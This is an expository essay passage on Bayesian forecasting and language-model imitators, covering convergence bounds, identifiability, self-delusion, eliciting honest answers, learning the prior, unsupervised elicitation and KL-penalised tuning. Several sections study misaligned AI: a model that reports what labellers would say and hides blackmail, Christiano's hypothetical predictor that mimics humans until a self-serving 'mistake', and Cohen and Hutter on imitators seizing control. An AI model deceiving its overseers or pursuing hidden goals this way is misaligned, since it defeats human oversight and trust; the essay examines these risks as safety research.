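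The words "according to the person" matter because, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes, the theorem on its usual Bayesian reading concerns only what a forecaster believes. The reader should believe that the mimic's forecasts will approach hers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will if books don't behave as she thinks.

### How fast the forecasts converge

Johnston leaves open how long convergence takes in practice. A standard result provides a limit when the mimic's prior gives a definite weight to the person's. Write F(x) for the probability that she gives to a whole sequence of data x, and P(x) for the mimic's. If P is a weighted average of many forecasters' probabilities, and hers have weight w, then

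P(x) ≥ w × F(x)

because the other forecasters can only add to the total. Dividing by P(x) and w and taking logarithms gives

log [F(x) ÷ P(x)] ≤ log(1/w)

The average of the left side over the sequences she expects is the KL divergence between the two forecasts of the whole sequence. By the chain rule, which *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states in this form, that divergence equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Therefore

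total expected KL divergence over all steps ≤ log(1/w)

Marcus Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses this bound to limit how often the forecasts can differ by a given amount. For the mimic and the person who is 90% sure, w is 5/9, so the total over all future tosses is at most 0.85 bits.

If w is 2^−20, or about one in a million, the total is at most 20 bits, so at most 200 steps can have an expected divergence above 0.1 bits. The table extends this to smaller divergences and converts them into differences in probability using an inequality that Hutter cites.

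| Expected divergence at one step | Most steps that can exceed it | Largest average difference in any event's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 200 | 19 percentage points |
| 0.01 bits | 2,000 | 6 percentage points |
| 0.001 bits | 20,000 | 2 percentage points |

If each step is a book, these numbers are large for a human reader, since someone who reads 50 books a year takes 40 years to read 2,000. The weight w could also be far smaller. If the mimic's prior gives equal weight to every possible one-megabyte program, and only one of them forecasts text as the reader does, then w is about 2^−8,000,000 and the limit rises to 80 million steps above 0.1 bits. If each step is a word, someone who reads 15,000 words a day needs about 15 years to read 80 million.

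The bound allows large divergences at any step. The mimic's predictions could match the reader's for 10,000 books and then diverge by all 20 bits on the next, by giving a one-in-a-million chance to something she considers certain.

The bound on divergence also assumes that the data follow the reader's own forecasts. For data from any other source, *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) guarantees only that the mimic's expected total log loss is at most log(1/w) higher than hers. The mimic can still do much better than she does, and if it learns patterns that she never notices, their forecasts can differ indefinitely. The forecasts would still converge if both priors gave some weight to the true source of the data, because each forecaster would then approach that source.

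Useful agreement is sometimes possible even when w is zero. Suppose a person knows that a coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time, while the mimic starts by treating every bias from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The mimic gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 60%, so their predictions for the whole infinite sequence of future tosses never come to agree. But after 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the mimic gives the next toss a 59.98% chance of heads. The total expected divergence between their predictions has no upper limit, but it grows by only about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. After 1,000 tosses it is about 4 bits, or 0.004 bits per toss.

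Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies this weaker kind of agreement, which covers only the near future and allows occasional exceptions. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) describes another weak form, which applies to data whose order carries no information and requires the posterior to settle on the true explanation. Either may be enough for someone who only wants to know about the next few books.

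### Why broad features are easier to forecast

A reader and a mimic may disagree about the exact text of the next book but agree about its genre. Suppose that, after the same history, they give these probabilities:

| Next book | Reader | Mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy with a dragon | 30% | 10% |
| Fantasy without a dragon | 20% | 40% |
| Another genre | 50% | 50% |

The KL divergence between the full forecasts is 0.28 bits, but the divergence between their forecasts of genre is zero, because both give fantasy 50%. Forecasts of a feature never diverge more than forecasts of the full detail, provided that both forecasters have the same history. Write X for the full book and Z for a feature that one can work out from it. The chain rule gives

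KL for X = KL for Z + average KL for X once Z is known

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence for Z is at most the divergence for X. Every limit in the previous section therefore also applies to features.

The reader with a notebook recorded genres and enjoyment, while the mimic learned from full texts, so their histories differ. Johnston offers two ways to deal with this. The first is to average the mimic's forecasts over all the texts that fit her notes, which gives the forecast it would make if it had only those notes. Merging of opinions then applies to the reader's forecast and this average. The second applies when the order of the books carries no information. Once the long-run frequencies of the features are known, the full texts then add nothing to a forecast of the next book's features, so the reader's forecast may approach the mimic's own.

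Her forecast can therefore be wrong for a particular request even if it is right on average. If she enjoys 90% of comic fantasy and 50% of grim fantasy, and the two are equally common, her forecast of 70% is correct for fantasy in general. But it is 20 points too low for the books the mimic writes when asked for jokes.

Features are also easier to learn to predict than exact words, because forecasting every word would require a good model of language. If a person starts with no idea how often she enjoys fantasy, and the true rate is 70%, her forecasts accumulate only about 2.4 bits of expected divergence from that rate over 100 books.

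### Do readers and language models meet the conditions?

In a reply to a comment on his post, Johnston lists four conditions for a person to foresee a mimic's answers. The mimic must be approximately a Bayesian learner and produce output by sampling from its forecasts. Its prior must overlap enough with the person's, and the two must learn from shared data.

Falck and co-workers found that real language models fail exact tests of Bayesian forecasting because their forecasts drift. But the bound follows from the inequality P(x) ≥ w × F(x) alone, so it covers any forecaster that satisfies the inequality, whatever computation it performs. Methods other than Bayesian averaging can also converge. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) proves a similar result for a method that forecasts from the single explanation giving the shortest combined description of itself and the data, provided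 the true explanation is among the candidates. These results make the first condition less demanding than it sounds, although they don't show that a trained network meets it.

Many programs adjust the model's probabilities before sampling from them. One common setting makes probable tokens more probable, for example by squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. A choice that was 70% to 30% then becomes 84% to 16%. A person who knew the setting could correct her forecast for a single token, but she would find it much harder to work out how thousands of such changes affect the plot of a novel.

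Overlap is the hardest condition to check because, as Johnston acknowledges, nobody can write down either prior. In his 2023 follow-up, he adds that a person can easily keep an open mind about simple features, such as whether a text is true or seems true. The mimic may be the one that lacks enough overlap, because it has to produce texts with those features.

For example, suppose a reader has found that 99% of the birthdays in obituaries are correct. She then gives a 90% chance that the next ten will all be correct. A mimic that has never encountered those ten people can only guess their birthdays, because other people's obituaries don't reveal them, so its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 365^10, or about 1 in 4 × 10^25. As the number of new people grows, the mimic's chance of getting every birthday right falls to zero, while the reader still expects 99% of the dates to be correct.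 The theorem therefore doesn't apply to birthdays, although it may still apply to the obituaries' length and tone.

The same failure explains why Johnston's father trusted GPT-3's invented references. In human writing, a complete reference is good evidence that the article exists.

A person and a language model share only part of their data. The model trains on far more text than anyone can read, and the person also learns from conversation and life. Both can still approach the same frequencies if their texts are representative of the same source. But a reader who knows only Victorian novels will wrongly predict the answers of an imitator that has learned mostly from websites.

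Johnston cites findings that count weakly against the importance of shared data. Krishna and colleagues found that models pretrained on a small set of text for one task sometimes performed about as well as models pretrained on a large, varied collection. Other researchers got good results after pretraining on nonsense text. If the pretraining data matter so little, it is harder to argue that models are useful because they match what people expect from that data. But these experiments measured performance on particular tasks, so they are weak evidence about open-ended requests. Johnston gives more weight to the fact that people can ask GPT-3 a question and get a sensible answer.

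### Histories that never repeat

A commenter on Johnston's post objected that nobody reads the same sequence of books twice. A forecaster who recorded every detail would know only that each of these exact books had appeared once, and could say nothing about the next one. Forecasting anything requires discarding information, and choosing what to discard amounts to choosing a simplified model of the world.

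Johnston replied, correctly, that merging of opinions doesn't depend on long-run frequencies. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* notes that the result for Bayesian forecasters doesn't require the data to be independent or to follow a pattern that is stable over time. A prior can connect a new book to earlier ones without any exact repetition, for example by treating books in the same genre as similar.

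However, the commenter's choice then becomes a choice of prior. Someone who thinks genre determines whether she will enjoy a book will learn different things from the same shelf than someone who thinks the author does. If each gives little weight to the other's way of grouping books, w is small and the bound allows them to disagree for a long time. Johnston agreed that the commenter had identified a real difficulty with convergence in practice.

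### Features that matter for usefulness and for safety

Johnston also raises the possibility that forecasts of different features converge at very different speeds. Someone could then predict whether a mimic will do a user's task but not whether its output will be safe.

Rare features are especially likely to cause this problem. Suppose a user expects 1 in 10,000 answers to contain dangerous advice, but the model's true rate is 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence between these forecasts is only 0.00097 bits per answer, so a bound of 20 bits in total would allow this tenfold disagreement to continue for more than 20,000 answers. A user who asked 1,000 questions and got no dangerous advice would also learn little, because a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of producing none.

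### Predictors that can do more than the people they predict

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the idea that language models are imitators, arguing that predicting a person's words can demand more ability than writing them. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by the two primes. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the product has to factorise it to predict the primes, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, a scientist reports an experiment's result after observing it, but the model has to predict the result from the description of the method.

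Human ability therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what prediction training rewards. Some people replied that human brains also predict what their senses will detect, so predicting text isn't clearly harder than being human. Others doubted that real networks could ever predict so well. Neither reply undermines the example of the primes, which shows only that the lowest possible loss requires an ability the author of the page didn't need.

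Johnston's argument also applies to mimics with superhuman ability. Suppose a mimic continues a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A reader who can't factorise large numbers can still predict that the factors will be correct, because in human-written lists they almost always are. A weak mimic would surprise her by printing two wrong numbers, while a superhuman one would do what she expected. So greater ability can improve synchronisation on a broad feature such as correctness, even as the mimic becomes far better than her at predicting the exact digits. But the ability to factorise large numbers would also break some common forms of encryption, a consequence she may not have considered.

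### Would a very advanced imitator still behave like a person?

Cohen and Hutter make a related argument about extreme cases in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. An advanced imitator should be hard to distinguish from a human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction, so a model that gained control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation.

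Johnston's reader needs to know how often the mimic's output will have a given feature, so her prior must overlap with the mimic's. Cohen and Hutter need to predict only that the imitator won't do something no human has done, and they don't rely on any particular person's expectations.

Cohen and Hutter also reply to Yudkowsky's argument that a model able to imitate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that this part of the model might pursue a goal of its own. They answer that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. To imitate someone planning a factory, a model may have to work out which emails that person would send, but working this out doesn't send them.

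The AI researcher Paul Christiano offers another argument, which he considers possibly correct. A good predictor has to consider many explanations of its data. One might be that a non-human intelligence is producing the text, copying humans perfectly until it makes a well-timed "mistake" that serves its own interests.

The bound on total divergence doesn't exclude this. Both explanations give the same probability to all the text so far, so training data can't change the odds between them. If the model's prior favours the human explanation by 1,000 to 1, the model still has about a 0.1% chance of making the mistake when the two explanations first predict different text. That would add only about 0.0014 bits to the total divergence.

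Any reassurance therefore has to come from the prior. Cohen and Hutter argue that the second explanation is needlessly complicated. Christiano's beings would have to choose which world to copy from some range of important and exploitable worlds, and a predictor could use the simpler explanation that its data came from a world in that range, without the beings. This is a good reason to expect the second explanation to have a low probability, but it doesn't show how low. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators. They consider long-term planners much more dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible.

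### Testing whether forecasts carry over

Johnston proposes a test of synchronisation. Volunteers label human-written and generated texts, for example by whether they enjoyed each one. A researcher trains one classifier (a program that predicts the labels) on the human-written texts and another on some of the generated texts, then tests both on the remaining generated texts. If the theory is right, the gap between their scores should shrink as the mimic improves. Without the second classifier, the researcher couldn't tell whether the first did badly because generated texts differ from human ones or because the labels on generated texts are harder to predict.

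The test works best for classifiers that rely on indirect clues. A classifier trained on human writing might learn that a reference with an author, a journal and a year is nearly always real. It would then wrongly accept references that a mimic had made up. A classifier trained on generated text would learn that this clue is unreliable. A perfect classifier that applied the volunteers' standards to the whole text would work equally well on any text, so the gap would be zero even for a poor mimic.

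A small gap could also hide a lack of variety. If an imitator wrote the same typical fantasy novel every time, a classifier trained on human books might always label it correctly, even though the reader expected a mixture. Researchers would also need to compare how often each label occurs in the two sets.

Johnston doesn't report any results from this test, but two of the coin-tossing experiments bear on the same prediction. The transformer that Aswadi and co-workers tested matched the exact posterior, so someone who knew how they had generated its training data could have foreseen the average frequency of heads in its output and how much that frequency would vary. With the language models that Falck and co-workers tested, someone who expected the tosses to continue like those of a real coin would have predicted the next 25 more accurately than the next 100.

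## Questions that more data of the same kind cannot settle

Two forecasters can come to agree about every future observation and still disagree about what produces those observations. Suppose a courier repeatedly weighs the same two parcels, always together, on a scale with a typical error of 1 kg. Before weighing them, she expects each parcel to weigh about 5 kg, give or take 2 kg. The table shows her remaining uncertainty as standard deviations, assuming bell-curve priors.

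| Weighings | Total weight | Difference between the parcels | First parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 kg | 2.83 kg | 2.00 kg |
| 1 | 0.94 kg | 2.83 kg | 1.49 kg |
| 100 | 0.10 kg | 2.83 kg | 1.42 kg |
| 10,000 | 0.01 kg | 2.83 kg | 1.41 kg |

The weighings determine the total weight but don't change her uncertainty about the difference between the two parcels. Her uncertainty about the first parcel's weight falls a little, because the total rules out both parcels being very light or both being very heavy, but it never falls below 1.41 kg.

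If the readings average 14 kg, she ends up expecting each parcel to weigh 7 kg. A colleague who began by expecting the second parcel to be 3 kg heavier ends up expecting 5.5 kg and 8.5 kg. Both forecast 14 kg for the next weighing, so they have the same log loss, and more weighings of this kind cannot show which of them is closer to the truth.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind being collected would determine its value. The difference between the parcels' weights isn't identifiable, because every possible reading is equally probable whether they weigh 7 and 7 kg or 5.5 and 8.5 kg. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, as they did for the smudged digit, and the odds between the two answers stay at their prior value. A different kind of data can change those odds. Once the total is known, weighing the first parcel once on its own would reduce the uncertainty about its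 weight to 0.82 kg, which 10,000 joint weighings could not do.

Questions that more data of the same kind cannot settle differ from questions that merely lack data. A stranger's birthday missing from the training text is still identifiable, because one more obituary could supply it. But *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in data about human behaviour that do not shrink as the sample grows, such as those that arise when people refuse to answer sensitive questions.

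### When a model takes its own choice as evidence

Hidden causes create this problem for models that act as well as predict. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

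The expert opens box 1 in half of the records and box 2 in the other half, and always finds the prize. A model trained on these records correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Given the expert's choice, it also correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It draws one at random from its 50% forecast, say box 1. If it then treats "box 1" as it treated the expert's choices, it becomes certain that the prize is there, although the real chance is still 50%. Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box opened. The model has calculated

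P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

where the sum runs over the two positions of the prize. The mistake is in the last factor. The expert's choice depended on θ, so it carried information about θ, but the model's random choice did not. Ortega and colleagues call the result a self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, meaning choices imposed from outside the system that the records describe. In the notation of causal inference, do(a) stands for such a choice. Because it says nothing about what came before it, the prior on θ stays in place:

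P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

Applying this remedy requires knowing what causes what, which can't be learned from the records. Ortega and colleagues point out that certainty would be the right answer if the choice came first and determined where the prize was. For example, a generous host might put the prize in whichever box the player picks. The records would look the same if an expert were choosing between two boxes whose contents were already fixed, so no number of records could distinguish the two cases. But someone choosing at random would find the prize every time with the generous host and only half the time with the fixed boxes.

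The error can persist after repeated failures. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts by giving every lever a 20% chance of being the best, and pulls one. The table shows the probability it then assigns to that lever being the best.

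| Result of the pull | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 60% | 20% |
| Pays out | 82% | 43% |
| Doesn't pay out | 33% | 8% |

An expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, so an imitator that counts its own choice as evidence multiplies the odds that the lever is best by six. A failed pull only divides those odds by three, so the lever still looks better than it did before the pull, and the imitator tends to pull it again. In two of three simulated runs of 20 pulls, the imitator that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong lever. In one of those two runs, it pulled the same bad lever 19 times and collected five payouts. In all three runs where the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it ended on the best lever. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic in the table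 explains the pattern.

When a language model writes the birthday of someone it has never encountered, it draws a date at random. The date then appears in the model's context just as it would if an informed obituary writer had supplied it. If the user asks whether the date is certain, the continuation that best fits human writing is "yes", even though the model guessed.

When a model writes a novel, treating its earlier text as evidence does no harm, because the second chapter should follow from the first, as it would in a human author's novel. The delusion matters when the text makes claims about something outside it. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the observations already reveal the hidden cause. For example, if the user pastes the obituary into the prompt, the date is no longer hidden.

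Training on the model's own interactions can supply the correction. When the model opens boxes itself, half of its choices lead to a frog, and developers can add these outcomes to its training data. Its choices don't depend on where the prize is, so the ordinary frequencies in the new records equal those given by the intervention formula. Training on these records with ordinary log loss therefore leads the model to predict a 50% chance of a frog.

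To learn what to do next, a model also needs someone to demonstrate the right action in situations that its own choices have created. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model predicts what an expert who knows the hidden cause would do, then samples its own action. The expert states what they would have done, and the training penalty depends on the probability the model gave to that action. The episode then continues from the action the model chose.

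A fixed collection of demonstrations can't replace the expert. When the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of that record no longer applies, and another record that begins with the model's choice may come from a case with a different hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues stress that this "is not a problem of data sparsity", since the problem would persist even if the collection contained every possible sequence.

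Further training on a model's own answers should help it answer questions about birthdays only if the feedback depends on the real date. A grader who judges only whether an answer looks convincing adds no information about the date. Adding the model's unchecked text to the next training set makes matters worse, because the model learns from its own guesses as if informed people had written them.

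### Reporting what is true or what people would answer

The second case comes from *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021), in which Paul Christiano imagines a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers after watching what happened. At least two rules would fit those answers. The model could predict what will happen and translate that into words, or it could predict what will happen, including what the people labelling the data will write, and give their predicted answer.

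The two rules give different answers only when people are mistaken or deceived. If someone is secretly blackmailing Alice, a model following the first rule reports the blackmail, while one following the second reports that everything is normal, even if both make the same correct prediction of events.

More careful labellers would not remove this difference. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a follow-up, describes an ideal person who makes no errors of reasoning:

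human answer = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, s is a possible state of the world, O(s) is what a person would observe in that state, and ω is what the person did observe. The ideal person finds the posterior over all the states that fit the observation and answers from it, so two states that produce the same observation must get the same answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") gives the example of a diamond that is still on its pedestal in one case and gone in the other, with identical observations. Asked whether the diamond is there, a model that simulates a person answers "yes" both times, while one that translates its own prediction answers "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second.

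Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour the rule that predicts people. The first is that this rule may be simpler. Both rules need the same description of the world, which already includes people if it is good enough. The rule that predicts people then only has to point to one part of that description, what goes into the training set. The other rule needs a way to translate the description into ordinary language, which may take a lot of information. As an illustration, Christiano assumes 10,000 bits for the translation and 1,000 bits for the pointer. If each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, the rule that predicts people starts with an advantage of 2^9,000 to 1.

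His other reason is that people make mistakes, and only the second rule predicts them. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and people get 1% of them wrong, in ways that a good model of people could predict exactly. A rule that reports the truth, with a 1% allowance for error, then loses about 0.08 bits more per question than the second rule. Even if the truthful rule started with a 10,000-bit advantage, the second rule would overtake it after about 124,000 questions, so more data of the same kind would settle the matter in favour of the wrong rule.

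Christiano also outlined a way to remove this disadvantage by having the model contain both rules. The first stage of training specifies both rules and half of the description of the world, leaving out how people answer questions. The second stage specifies the rest, but considers only versions in which the two rules agree on a set of reliable answers. Very few imaginable people would use language correctly. If only 1 in 2^10,000 would, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits in the second stage, as many as translation added in the first. The total is then the same as for a model with only the rule that predicts people.

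That produces a tie at best. To break it, Christiano suggests adding questions that a single person gets wrong but that a slower process gets right by using recordings, many witnesses and help from other models. A rule that predicts the slower process would still fit these questions even though one that predicts the single person would not, so the proposal works only if the slower process is harder to describe. Christiano called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic". In his next post on the subject, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded but was reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with these two problems.

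According to the same post, many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about AI safety expect capable models to learn the honest rule anyway, because "answer as well as you can" seems natural to learn. One reason for doubt, given in a comment on the post, is that a model that represents the world in terms very unlike ours has to do extra work to turn its predictions into human concepts. The second rule takes hardly any extra work if the model already needs to predict people for some other task.

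### A prior that people can inspect

When the data leave two rules tied, the prior decides between them, so one response is to change the prior. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes uses dog breeds to explain a proposal of Christiano's. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the photographs that need labels stand on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in its lower half". Any person would prefer the first rule, but a neural network has no strong tendency to do so.

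The proposal is to search for written instructions, z, that score highly on

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where both probabilities are a person's own judgements. The first is how plausible the person finds the instructions. The second is how probable the person finds the label y for photograph x if the instructions are right, summed over the labelled photographs. Asking people about every candidate would take too long, so networks learn to imitate their judgements. People then use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns from that sample to label the rest. Every network only has to imitate people on cases like the ones it trained on, and the step from snow to grass rests on human judgement.

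This matches what a Bayesian with the person's prior would do, except that its simplest form keeps only the most probable instructions instead of averaging over all of them. It would also let people use lessons from more data than they could ever read, because z would contain those lessons.

It is hard to decide what z should be. Barnes notes that a text containing everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long, that searching over long texts is hard, and that some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may not fit into words that a person can use. Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But a note that mislabels a snow detector as a husky detector fits the labelled photographs as well as a correct note does. A person would have to notice that the supposed husky detector doesn't respond to ears, tail or fur.

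*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of the idea, reports that Christiano first imagined z as a huge library that another model would break down for people, but later thought it would have to resemble the structure of the network itself. If so, the proposal depends on people being able to understand what a network has learned, which is also an unsolved problem. The review quotes Barnes as saying in a 2021 interview that she and Christiano had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", although the direction seemed right.

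### Is truth the more compact explanation?

A more hopeful argument is that true answers have an advantage over false ones because they can be explained more simply. One set of arithmetic rules produces every correct sum, while wrong answers can differ in countless ways. If training favors short explanations, a network might therefore learn the rules and treat the errors as noise, even if half of its training answers are wrong.

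Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training transformers from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others each type of problem had a single false rule that produced all its errors.

The choice of measure affects the result. A random error could take about 12 forms on average, so a model that only copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. It would rank the correct solution higher in every pairwise comparison, even with no bias towards truth. Krestnikov therefore divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every error the generator could have made. A model that copies frequencies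 scores exactly 50% on this measure.

When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%. A comparison with only the error in the training data would have given 77.6%. The three smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they spread probability over solutions that never occurred. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model ranked the truth higher in most comparisons. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and were closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models ranked it higher in 72% of comparisons. When it supplied 80%, they ranked it higher in 90%.

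Between these extremes, the result depended on whether a model could predict the error from the problem. In one experiment, a digit in the problem determined which of several offsets the error used. A model with 474 million parameters scored 54.9% when the errors were random and 43.4% when they followed this pattern. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the error that the digit determined, at 65% to 35%.

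Krestnikov first attributed the preference for truth to compression, but withdrew that claim in the later version because storing more constants in the false rule didn't raise the correct solution's share. The models did favor the correct solution over one narrower false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models are small and the subject is mostly school mathematics, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems.

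The distinction between scattered and consistent errors still matters for Christiano's problem. Popular misconceptions are consistent errors, unlike careless slips in writing, and a model can often predict them from the kind of person writing. TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of such misconceptions, showed that the language models of the time repeated them.

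Always choosing the most probable output can hide part of the problem. When Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models generated solutions this way, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. The probability of random errors is spread over many wrong solutions, so the correct solution can be the most probable one even if its own probability has not increased.

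### Drawing out correct answers without reliable labels

If a pretrained model already represents the difference between true and false, developers may be able to use it without telling the model which statements are true. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score on

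α × (how well the other labels predict each label) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The pretrained model measures the first part. It receives all the other labelled examples in its prompt and gives a probability for the remaining label. The second part uses simple rules, such as that two different answers to one sum can't both be right. Without such rules, giving every example the same label can score well.

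The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the most probable label given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps those that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, the developer trains the model on the labels.

The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on reference labels, and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method. CCS looks inside the network for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

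| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The TruthfulQA result is the most direct evidence on whether the model's labels follow truth or popular belief. ICM's score doesn't measure truth, and a consistent set of misconceptions could also score well, yet most of the labels were true. However, the benchmark's questions may have appeared in the pretrained model's training text, which Wen and colleagues could not rule out because the Llama models' training data aren't public. People also wrote the reference answers, so the result doesn't show whether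 the labels follow what is true or what a careful fact-checker would say.

The blog posts provide a stronger test, because the correct labels come from the bloggers' own profiles and people are bad at the task. Five annotators reached only 60%, so the method must have done something other than imitate such annotators. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on maths and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring.

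Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They asked the model which of two poems was better, without telling it that they preferred poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favors mentioning the sun. ICM finds concepts that are already prominent in what the model has learned, so a user who wants the truth has to assume that truth is the most prominent concept that fits the examples.

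Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested situations in which it may not be. They examined several methods that use no labels, including CCS and a relative of ICM that needs less computation. They also tested "easy-to-hard" training, in which a program learns to recognise truth from simple labelled statements about which number is larger, then judges harder statements.

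Researchers first added irrelevant features to maths problems that had one right and one wrong solution. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers then asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct. For all but one kind of method, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched whether the statements were correct.

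Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. In practice nearly all the available examples would be safe, so 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. Each method's score was how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. No method that learned from these examples exceeded 75%. Easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use them, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance didn't always hurt CCS on the maths problems. It did about as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right.

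The last test mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics, so nearly all the variation in its scores would come from the maths. For every method that used no labels for the task, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation, even though some of these methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time.

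Combining several methods, or adding easy labelled examples to unlabelled ones, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself or any method that retrains the whole model, and they acknowledge that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic. They could measure these failures only because they had the correct labels. Someone using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no such labels. They might not discover that the method had found the wrong concept until after serious damage.

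## Asking for answers that score well

A reader who wants an exceptional novel instead of a typical one has to either describe what she wants in the prompt or use a model that a developer has tuned to write novels that score well. Developers usually tune models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a program that tests code, or a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

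### Reward minus a penalty

If a developer maximised only the average reward, the optimal model would always give the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. For example, a reader would get her favourite novel every time she asked for a book, even though she wouldn't want that.

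The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Write p(y) for the original model's probability of an answer y, q(y) for the tuned model's probability and r(y) for the reward. The developer then maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets how much extra reward justifies a given move. To find the best q, define a reweighted version of the original model,

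p_β(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [p_β(y) ÷ p(y)] + β log Z. When we put this into the objective, the terms in p cancel, which leaves

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p_β)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p_β, so the best tuned model is p_β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this proof, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula using calculus.

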